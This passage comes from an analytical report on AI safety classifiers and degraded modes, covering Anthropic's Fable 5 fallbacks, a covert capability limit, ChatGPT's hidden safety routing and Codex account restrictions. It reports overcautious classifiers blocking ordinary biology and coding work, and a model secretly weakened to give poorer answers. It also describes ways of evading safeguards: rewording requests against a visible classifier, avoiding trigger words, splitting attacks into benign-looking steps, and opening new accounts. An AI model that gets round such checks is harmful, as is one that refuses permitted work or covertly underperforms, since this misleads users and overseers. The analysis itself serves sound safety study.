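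Some developers will want this default because they have tested their product with only one model. But if a developer overlooks the setting, users get no answer to flagged requests, so the lost benefit (d) is 1 for a request that the apps would have answered.

Once an API conversation has fallen back to the weaker model, later requests with fallback enabled go straight to that model for about an hour. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably decline again. This delay also serves as the kind of minimum stay in the degraded mode that Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

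A classifier can also fire when Fable 5 is partway through an answer. If the developer is streaming the output, the weaker model continues from the text already streamed, but it does not receive Fable 5's reasoning or unfinished tool calls.

Fallback also needs spare capacity, because the API skips the weaker model and returns the refusal if that model has reached its rate limit. If an update made the classifier flag thousands of a developer's users at once, requests that the weaker model would normally answer could be refused. Waymo's quick confirmation checks similarly became long waits during the San Francisco blackout.

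### A wide safety margin instead of a delay

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic gave two reasons for broadening their coverage. It was worried about well-resourced groups using its models for dangerous biological research, and the models had become better at practical scientific work.

One test concerned adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

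In another exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the result suggests that the model can replace some scarce expertise. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to develop new biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

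A classifier has trouble separating work on weapons from medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with either could look like a request for help with a weapon, and vice versa.

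Anthropic pictures biology requests on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The classifier blocks the harmful end, the dual-use requests next to it, and beyond those a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless. At launch the margin was so wide that the classifier caught almost every biology question.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and dual-use requests should score at least 60. If the classifier can be wrong by up to 20 points, its operator has to set the boundary at 40 to catch them all, and many harmless requests will score above it. If retraining cuts the largest error to 5 points, the operator can raise the boundary to 55 and still catch them all. A wide margin therefore partly reflects the classifier's errors, and better training can shrink it.

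Anthropic chose broad coverage so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner. It estimates that refining the classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

The wide margin was better for users than a delay, which would have kept Fable 5 from everyone, including programmers who never ask about biology. Instead, programmers got Fable 5 in June. Biologists mostly got Opus 4.8, which they would have been using during a delay anyway.

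People whom a failed classifier might harm gain less from an early release, because an unreleased model is safer than one behind a new safeguard. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 in June after a bypass, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. The case for launching early therefore depends on both how well the classifiers resist attack and how much they inconvenience users.

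### Who ran into the classifiers

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. Independent testers triggered the classifiers more often, partly because their tests contain far more science than ordinary conversations. *The Batch*, an AI newsletter, collected several of their results in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that reviewed the system card, gives the figure for Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line.

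| Use or test | Share affected by a refusal or fallback |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions at launch | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions | 9% of questions |
| Terminal-Bench | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks |

The 5 percent figure is an average over all users, but the classifiers affected users unevenly. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, met refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. A microbiologist might hardly ever get an answer from Fable 5, even though a novelist could use it for months without a fallback.

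Some of the blocked questions were very basic. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained on X that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. One post on X is weak evidence about a classifier, but both complaints fit Anthropic's admission that it launched with nearly all of biology blocked.

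Long tasks give the classifiers more chances to fire. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of triggering a classifier, a 50-step task has about a 40 percent chance of at least one fallback. In an app, everything after that step runs on Opus unless somebody switches back. This is a particular drawback for Fable 5 because Anthropic says the model's lead over other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex.

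In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 percent when it ran the whole test. The comparison is rough because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. Still, these users seem to have received something close to Opus 4.8's performance when they most needed Fable 5's.

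The notice also works less well for an agent than for a person in a chat. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch as an event in its log but did not mention it in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. A company that runs agents unattended would have to do the same, or it could mistake a weaker model's work for Fable 5's.

### Fallback compared with blocking

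Vals AI directly compared degrading with blocking. It ran its tests with fallback enabled, so that Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, then rescored the results, counting every refusal as a failure.

| Vals AI test | With fallback | With refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index, the company's overall measure | 75.14% | 74.92% |

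On GPQA Diamond, blocking would have moved the product from second place to 94th. The overall index hardly changed, because the classifiers rarely flagged the business tasks that make up most of it. The session data show the same pattern. Whether Anthropic blocked flagged requests or answered them with a weaker model would matter a great deal to scientists but very little to most users.

The GPQA scores also give a rough upper limit on d for the questions that Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 alone earned 55.56 points, so a perfect model could have earned at most 44.44 more on those questions. Opus 4.8 earned 37.62, so it kept at least about 85 percent of the available benefit, and d is at most about 0.15.

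An exam understates how much worse the fallback model is, though. Its questions are short and have known answers, and the best models already get most of them right, which leaves Fable 5 little room to score higher. A researcher who wants help with a month of protein design loses much more than 15 percent when Opus 4.8 takes over. The exam also includes no attackers, so it doesn't measure the remaining harm (r).

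As of September 2026, Anthropic charges API customers for the input when its classifier for biology, distillation or frontier AI development stops a request before any output appears. It does this to make large-scale probing of its safeguards more expensive, and says it chose the categories with the fewest false positives. Cybersecurity requests stopped at that stage are free. Because the charge is small unless someone sends thousands of variations, it probably affects attackers more than legitimate users, although a vaccine laboratory with a busy automated system would notice it too.

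### The August retraining

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, describing harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. The team then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

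In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent across its products. The Claude apps and Anthropic's own developer platform had it on 6 August, but customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it later. In the meantime, the same question could get an answer from Fable 5 in one product and from an Opus model in another.

The effect also differed by occupation:

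- Members of the public can ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, and students can use it to learn biology.
- Doctors and nurses get more help with clinical tasks.
- Researchers in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design still get an Opus model for much of their work. Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also reported that dual-use work remained barred. These researchers can use the full model only through trusted access.

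The 85 percent figure also shows how wide the original margin was. If the tests resemble real use, about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks in June were for requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later. The retraining clearly reduced d for the people who made those requests. Its effect on r is harder to judge, because the announcement says only that the classifier "generally" catches dangerous research and gives no miss rate.

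### What the weaker model leaves in place

With a fallback, users can still get whatever help the weaker model can and will give. Anthropic tested this on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. Fable 5 made no progress when Anthropic blocked flagged responses. With fallback on, it scored about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was answering the flagged requests. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

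As long as Opus 4.8 is available to everybody, falling back to it adds very little harm compared with a block and is far more useful to legitimate users. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can pick Opus 4.8 from the menu and send the same message a few seconds later. Anthropic therefore made most of the decision about r when it released Opus 4.8.

Fallback is harder to justify when the alternative is letting Fable 5 answer, because a weaker model gives worse answers to everyone. If Opus 4.8 gave legitimate users 60 percent of the benefit and attackers 60 percent of the help that Fable 5 would, d would be 0.4 and r would be 0.6, which is no better than refusing requests at random.

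Answering flagged requests with Opus 4.8 may preserve more of the benefit than of the harm. The disasters that worry Anthropic would take many difficult steps of design and laboratory work, where Fable 5 is furthest ahead. Most people ask about things that Opus 4.8 also knows, as the GPQA result suggests. The argument is much weaker for drug designers, whose legitimate work also consists of long, difficult projects. If the fallback removes most of the harmful help in their field, it probably removes most of the useful help too.

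The value of r also changes whenever the operator upgrades the fallback model, even if the classifier stays the same. If the old fallback model could give an attacker a tenth of the help that Fable 5 could, and its replacement can give a third, r rises from 0.1 to 0.33. Legitimate users also benefit from the upgrade, so d falls, and the operator has to work out which change matters more.

In June, Anthropic's rule for its apps was to send flagged requests to the most recent Opus model, then Opus 4.8. Documentation for a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute listed Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback at the time. By August, flagged biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5.

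Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains why the company accepted that upgrade. Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could produce novel and risky discoveries. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5 biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion about Opus 5.5, the next model in the series. Opus 5.5 is capable enough in biology for Anthropic to give it classifiers similar to Fable 5's, so it needs a fallback model too. In cybersecurity, even Opus 5 has a fallback, Opus 4.8, for requests such as exploit generation and penetration testing.

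| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 fall back to | Opus 5.5 falls back to | Opus 5 falls back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic's *Fallback credit* now lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted fallbacks for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The June rule would now send dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.5, whose own classifiers are meant to keep such requests from reaching it. A sensible operator chooses the fallback model separately for each subject and retests the choice before every upgrade.

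This arrangement requires the operator to keep old models running. If Anthropic retired Opus 4.8, it would have to find another model that can help with ordinary security work but would be of little use to an intruder. As all models improve, fewer will meet both requirements.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Because the new model was better at cyberattacks, the company widened the safety margin on its cyber classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 nevertheless reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

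The two statements are compatible partly because of how Anthropic counts false positives. In this document, the term means a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". A harmless request inside the safety margin doesn't count, because Anthropic meant to block it. In August the company had used the term for those requests. The user gets an Opus model whether or not the request counts as a false positive, so the total number of harmless requests that fall back is a better measure of d than the false positive rate.

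Fable 5.1 lets all users ask for help finding vulnerabilities in source code, which a program's maintainer normally has. Asking it to write an attack that exploits a vulnerability still triggers a fallback. This is roughly the degraded mode imagined for the network-software request at the beginning, except that here a classifier flags requests and a second model answers the flagged ones. Overall, Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers are still more likely to fire than those of Opus 5.

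Anthropic has also added a check for what the classifiers miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude receives a short instruction after each response to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, the method caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of the conversations that the classifier did not consider potentially harmful.

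Self-assessment happens too late to block the answer being assessed, so it can't replace fallback. It is also less independent than a separate classifier because the model is judging its own answer. But it has exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, and the company uses its results to improve the other classifiers. The discovery of that misuse is some of the best evidence that r was higher than the classifiers alone would have indicated.

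Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, again as one of two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both use the same underlying model. The public version has strong cyber and biology safeguards, and organisations that need the other version can apply for it. The price fell by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and $40 per million output tokens.

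The capability gap between the best model and the next one down may be too small for the fallback system to work well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a biology exercise from the new system card. Graders estimated that people without AI would have needed 15 working days to produce the work of teams using Mythos 5.2, and 8.4 to produce the work of teams using Opus 5.5. By that crude measure, Opus 5.5 provides more than half as much help as Mythos 5.2, which is a good reason not to use it as the fallback for biology.

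## Restrictions the user is not told about: Fable 5 and ChatGPT

When Fable 5 routes a biology question to an Opus model, the user sees a notice. OpenAI and Anthropic have each also introduced a restriction without such a notice. In September 2025, ChatGPT began moving some sensitive messages to another model and identified that model only if the user asked. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a hidden limit on how well it helped with frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable new models. Anthropic dropped the secrecy a day later, but its reasons for trying it apply to any restriction that somebody might want to get around.

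### ChatGPT's safety routing

OpenAI had good reason to worry about how its models responded to people in distress. The Decoder reports that an update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 made the model so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, and OpenAI withdrew the update. But many users were attached to GPT-4o, and complained that GPT-5, released that August, was cold.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) said that ChatGPT would soon send conversations with signs of "acute distress" to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI planned to do this with ChatGPT's existing router, software that chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were more resistant to prompts meant to make them break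 those guidelines.

Late that month, users noticed the switching. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router judged each message separately, so a user could get one reply from GPT-5 in the middle of a conversation with GPT-4o. ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

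This is a weak form of disclosure because users have to suspect a switch before they ask about it, and someone in acute distress is unlikely to be thinking about model versions. The question is also a new message, so the router may send it to a different model from the one that wrote the answer the user is asking about.

Many of those who objected were paying subscribers who wanted to stay with a particular model. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that they could not turn the routing off. One complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and a model menu that no longer meant anything.

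The routing also seemed to extend well beyond acute distress. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges using technical data that identified the model behind each reply. The model that Lex, a pseudonymous user, had selected answered "Distil that last reply for me." But a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which included a pet name for the chatbot. The two messages came at different points in the conversation, so the affectionate wording may not have been the only cause. One person's conversations also can't show how often this happened to others.

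### What OpenAI changed and measured

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the updated model handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking, so OpenAI began routing sensitive messages to it when the user had chosen a non-reasoning model. Replies came sooner, but ChatGPT still named the model only when asked. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users could no longer be routed away from it. The notes list no routing notice or way to opt out through August 2026, but they cover models, not every ChatGPT feature.

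OpenAI also measured whether the newer model was safer. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians compared the updated GPT-5's answers in difficult conversations with GPT-4o's. GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesired answers on psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 42 percent fewer on emotional reliance, and 52 percent fewer on self-harm and suicide. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, so these percentages are imprecise.

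This comparison fits the router well, because the router replaced GPT-4o's answer to a sensitive message with GPT-5's. If undesired answers are a fair stand-in for harm, the remaining harm (r) is between about 0.48 and 0.61, and the routing is worthwhile only if the lost benefit (d) is below roughly 0.4 to 0.5. It probably is, since GPT-5 still answers the message. But OpenAI tested conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the results are weak evidence about people who sent harmless messages and simply preferred GPT-4o's tone.

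Those people probably made up most of the users affected. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier finds 90 percent of these messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 45 that show real signs and about 1,000 that don't. In a footnote, OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a rare disease and wrote that it has to tolerate some false positives.

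### Fable 5's hidden limit

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 listed the subjects that would trigger a visible fallback. The restriction on frontier AI development was not on that list and appeared only in the 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original wording. The restriction covered work such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

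Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic named three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction.
- Steering vectors are patterns of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it.

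Some news reports, including Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026), described a hidden switch to a weaker model. The difference between switching models and weakening Fable 5 itself matters for r, because anyone can test Opus 4.8 to find out how much help a fallback leaves, but only Anthropic could test the weakened Fable 5. Altering a model can also have unintended effects. Anthropic reports in the revised system card that early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures.

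Anthropic restricted this work partly because it was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models might be as risky as its own but have weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but that rule does little to stop people who are willing to break it. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company did not want foreign adversaries using Claude to improve their AI chips.

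Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and by the next day had backed down from its covert capability limits. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now get the same visible fallback as requests on biology and cybersecurity.

### The argument for secrecy

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes and expands on. The argument runs as follows:

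1. A visible restriction shows users which of their requests the classifier flags.
2. Somebody who wants to get past it can use that information to keep rewording a request until it gets through.
3. To withstand this, the operator has to make the classifier more robust, which in practice means flagging more of the requests that resemble the forbidden ones.
4. A broader classifier also flags more harmless requests.
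5. A hidden restriction gives away much less, so it can stay narrow and affect fewer legitimate users.

The first two premises are sound. Mowshowitz calls a visible classifier an "oracle" for anyone trying to evade it. He quotes two researchers who said they avoided certain words, such as "improve", to keep Fable 5 working on their projects, although he suspects they were mostly joking.

Anthropic's experience partly supports the third and fourth. The company warned that making the restriction visible would mean more false positives while it improved the classifier. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported a fallback to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. But visible safeguards need not stay this broad. The August retraining greatly narrowed the biology classifier, whose fallbacks were visible. Anthropic also said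 that hidden safeguards were quicker to ship, which concerns its launch date more than what visible safeguards can eventually achieve.

The fifth premise is less plausible when applied to the people Anthropic most wanted to stop. Another commenter argued that a capable group could learn to recognise weakened answers by comparing many of them. A third replied that this would take far more attempts than if a notice disclosed the restriction, and that Anthropic might spot the unusual traffic. Both points seem right. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but a foreign AI developer is better able than almost anyone to do the extra work.

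*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic did not use secrecy for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which is odd if secrecy protects so well. One possible reason is that a hidden error in the answer to a toxicology question, for example, could injure somebody. But that would mean weakened answers can themselves do harm, which the argument for secrecy leaves out.

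The argument also counts only the people the restriction affects, but many more may worry that it affects them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes conversations with many AI safety researchers in one day. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the hidden limit, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. "You can’t have people nervous to talk to your model," Mowshowitz wrote.

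He suggests some illustrative figures. Out of a million requests, the hidden limit would weaken the answers to 300. Suppose a visible limit would divert ten times as many, or 3,000, to a fallback, and that a weakened answer harms a user as much as a fallback does. Suppose also that secrecy makes people doubt the answers to 3 percent of all requests, or 30,000. The hidden limit then does more harm overall if each doubt does more than 9 percent as much harm as a fallback. Nobody has measured these quantities, but the harm is probably above that threshold for a researcher who repeats an experiment because the model's advice might have been deliberately poor.

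### What users lose by not knowing

A user who doesn't know that an answer was weakened has no reason to try another tool, ask a colleague or treat the answer with more caution, as they could after a visible fallback. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 why a training run keeps failing, and it suggests a plausible but poor fix. She may spend a week and a lot of computing time on it, and end up worse off than if the model had refused. In that case d is greater than 1, as it was for the business owner who received incomplete security advice. Here even an expert might not notice the problem, because no step is missing and the answer is just not as good as it could have been.

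Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available AI models, objected mainly to the loss of trust. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accused Anthropic of "misleading their users" and wrote that he could not trust the model in his own field. He objected less to the visible cyber and biology filters, which he found frustrating but consistent. Willison (2026) similarly objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

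Mowshowitz replies that every AI company already restricts some of its models' answers in ways users can't see, for example by training them to avoid sexual content. That is true, but training usually produces one model for everyone, so an outsider who tests it learns what other users will get. Fable 5's hidden limit depended on the request, so someone could test the model on ordinary programming, find it excellent, and still get worse answers on the work they needed it for.

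Evaluators face the same problem. Suppose Fable 5 could complete 60 of 100 AI research tasks, but the hidden limit reduces this to 45. A tester would unknowingly test the restricted model, report 45, and underestimate how much the model could speed up AI research, which governments and safety researchers particularly want to track. When Fable 5 refused science questions openly, Vals AI could count the refusals and publish its scores with and without them. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* noted that if outside tests fell short of Anthropic's published scores, the company could always attribute the gap to its safeguards.

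Users also can't appeal mistakes they can't see. People complain about visible false positives, and developers use the complaints to improve their classifiers. Without that feedback, the classifier may stay inaccurate or gradually cover more subjects, and users would notice only that the model seemed worse. When Anthropic made the restriction visible, it also told users where to report mistakes: a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps, and an appeal form for the API.

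The hidden limit also served Anthropic's commercial interests. The company has less reason to correct this limit's mistakes than the biology classifier's, because hindering someone who is building a language model may hold back a competitor, while blocking a harmless biology question annoys a customer and gains the company nothing. Will Brown of the AI start-up Prime Intellect said the policy sounded to him like "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the covert approach "shockingly hostile".

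Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, disputed Anthropic's safety reasoning. He argued that if the company wanted to slow AI development, it should give everyone else access to its best model and agree not to use that model for its own frontier research. This would remove Anthropic's advantage, but it would also help the less careful developers the company said it was worried about.

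Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had both safety and competitive motives, and considers both legitimate. A company may reasonably refuse to help competitors build a rival product, but it can do so openly, as Anthropic now does. Mixed motives give outsiders a reason to check where the line falls, and they can at least begin to do so when every fallback is visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the reversal but wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely.

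### What a notice should disclose

A provider can tell users that a restriction applied, which category their request fell into, and exactly what triggered the restriction. These details differ in how much users need them and how much they help an attacker.

| Information | Who needs it | Value to somebody probing the system |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction applied | Anyone who relies on the answer, including evaluators | High: it shows which attempts failed |
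| The category | Users who want to appeal, rephrase or apply for trusted access | Usually low: they know what they were asking for |
| The exact trigger | Users with long documents or automated tasks | High: it shows what to change |

Users most need to know that a restriction applied, but that is also most of what an attacker wants to know. An operator can't tell users without also telling attackers, at least until it has checked people's identities. It can still make probing more expensive, as Anthropic does by charging for some of the API requests its classifiers stop.

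Telling the user which category triggered a restriction adds little risk. Someone trying to build a weapon already knows that the request concerned biology. The word "biology" does help a student who has uploaded a long history book, because it points to the chapter that triggered the restriction. Naming the category is riskier when a request touches several restricted subjects, because it then reveals which classifier reacted.

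Telling that student exactly what triggered the restriction would save them the most time, but an attacker could use the same information to remove one passage after another until the request got through. A human reviewer can check the trigger privately and correct the mistake, which is slower but reveals much less. After its reversal, Anthropic promised to make every fallback visible to users and to give API customers a reason for each refusal, but it did not promise to identify the words responsible.

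An operator that still worries about users probing the restrictions could delay the notice, perhaps by giving each customer a weekly count of restricted requests. That would warn an evaluator before publication without giving much help to someone rewording a request minute by minute. It would come too late for the engineer whose training run is failing.

The balance is different for ChatGPT's routing, because few people are trying to defeat a system meant to help them. A visible notice does have a real drawback, since some users might learn to hide their distress to keep a model they prefer. Neither Turley's statement nor the October release notes explain why OpenAI left out a notice. If most flagged messages are harmless, a notice that the user seems distressed would usually be wrong, and it could upset users who are distressed. A neutral label naming the model that answered, with a link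 to an explanation of the routing, would avoid both problems.

ChatGPT users may also find it harder to tell what triggered a restriction. OpenAI later developed safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs. They are kept for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use them in rare, high-risk situations. The notes could help ChatGPT recognise danger in a message that looks harmless by itself. But because of them, a novelist who described a character's suicide last week might get an unusually cautious answer today, with nothing in the current conversation to explain it. A notice that the answer drew on an earlier conversation would let her correct the misunderstanding.

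## Restrictions on whole accounts: Codex and ChatGPT's age estimates

Restricting an account instead of a single answer also affects the user's unrelated work. OpenAI restricts accounts in Codex, its coding agent, when it suspects that a user is preparing cyberattacks, and in ChatGPT when it estimates that a user is under 18. A mistaken restriction in either product can last until the user acts to correct it, so the process for lifting restrictions matters as much as the process for imposing them.

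### A model that might be dangerous

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The company classifies a model as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but could not rule it out, so the company treated the model as High.

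GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber evaluations. It completed 80 percent of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, but solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security lab Irregular.

Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, approved of the decision: "If you don't know that it isn't High, then it is High." The expected-loss comparison partly supports this rule when the response is a degraded mode. If OpenAI thought there was an even chance that the model had the dangerous ability, and no serious harm could follow if it didn't, the expected harm (H) would be half what it would be if OpenAI were certain the model had the ability. A good degraded mode can remain the best choice even when estimates of H differ by a factor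 of ten, so an operator can often choose it before knowing what the model can do.

Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI also delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. Paying ChatGPT users got the model immediately, with monitoring.

### From one flag to a restricted account

OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as stealing credentials. The rest of the system works in stages:

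1. A fast classifier checks whether a request or response concerns cybersecurity at all.
2. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether the content is low-risk, high-risk but possibly legitimate, or harmful. Large-scale scanning and complex exploits fall into the middle group.
3. Some high-risk traffic goes to a less capable model. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, identifies it as GPT-5.2.
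4. OpenAI counts strikes against each account and sends some cases to expert reviewers. After repeated flags, Vaughan writes, every request from the account goes to the weaker model.
5. The user can wait for the restriction to lift, or verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that OpenAI launched on the same day as the model.

Counting strikes makes repeated attempts harder. In the earlier example, ten attempts with a one in ten chance each gave an attacker a 65 percent chance of success. If the account loses the stronger model after three flags, that chance falls to 27 percent. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a single message that bypassed the monitor on 78 percent of a set of forbidden tasks, with up to 200 attempts allowed at each. An ordinary account that failed so often would probably attract attention before it succeeded.

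An attacker can still open another account, and OpenAI lists banned users returning under new identities as a remaining risk. Strikes also do little against someone who divides an attack into steps that each look low-risk, because those steps are not flagged and so add no strikes.

The benefit that legitimate users lose (d) is much larger when whole accounts are rerouted instead of single requests. Suppose one in 20 of a developer's requests concerns security, and each request loses a fifth of its benefit when GPT-5.2 answers it. She would lose 1 percent of the product's total benefit if only her security requests were rerouted, but 20 percent if her whole account were.

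Rerouting to GPT-5.2 also leaves much of the harm in place. OpenAI ran GPT-5.3-Codex and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 on 11 of its simulated attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten and GPT-5.2 solved seven, which suggests a remaining harm (r) of roughly 0.7. At that value, rerouting is worthwhile only if d is below 0.3. The estimate is crude because a model needed only one success in 16 trials to pass, which hides differences in reliability. According to Vaughan, GPT-5.2 is stricter about security work, and its refusals would lower r but raise d for honest security engineers.

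### The wrong people in February

Within a week of the launch, paying users noticed that Codex had become slower and worse. *Ask HN* (2026), a forum post by one of them, includes a log from 12 February in which GPT-5.2 answered in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. The user had received no notice, and later reported that the rerouting had returned even though they had verified their identity.

Part of the trouble was apparently a bug that wrongly flagged some users, which OpenAI appears to have fixed. Separately, Codex didn't notify users when it restricted them. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, appears to quote company staff who planned to add notifications and a link to the identity check throughout Codex. Until then, users had to discover the restriction themselves before they could try to get it lifted, much as ChatGPT users had to guess that a router had changed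 their model.

Fixing the bug did not end the false positives. Vaughan lists ordinary tasks that developers say triggered the classifier, including login code, network protocols and programs that handle cookies. In April, one user reported being flagged while reorganising the interface of their own software. A later guide, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), adds words such as "token", "secrets" and "sync" to the list. Vaughan also describes flags that carried over into unrelated sessions and survived logging out.

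A restriction that persists after logout makes sense against attackers, who would otherwise log out to escape it. But wrongly flagged users stay restricted if they can't complete the identity check meant to lift it, and Vaughan reports that the check was sometimes blocked for their accounts.

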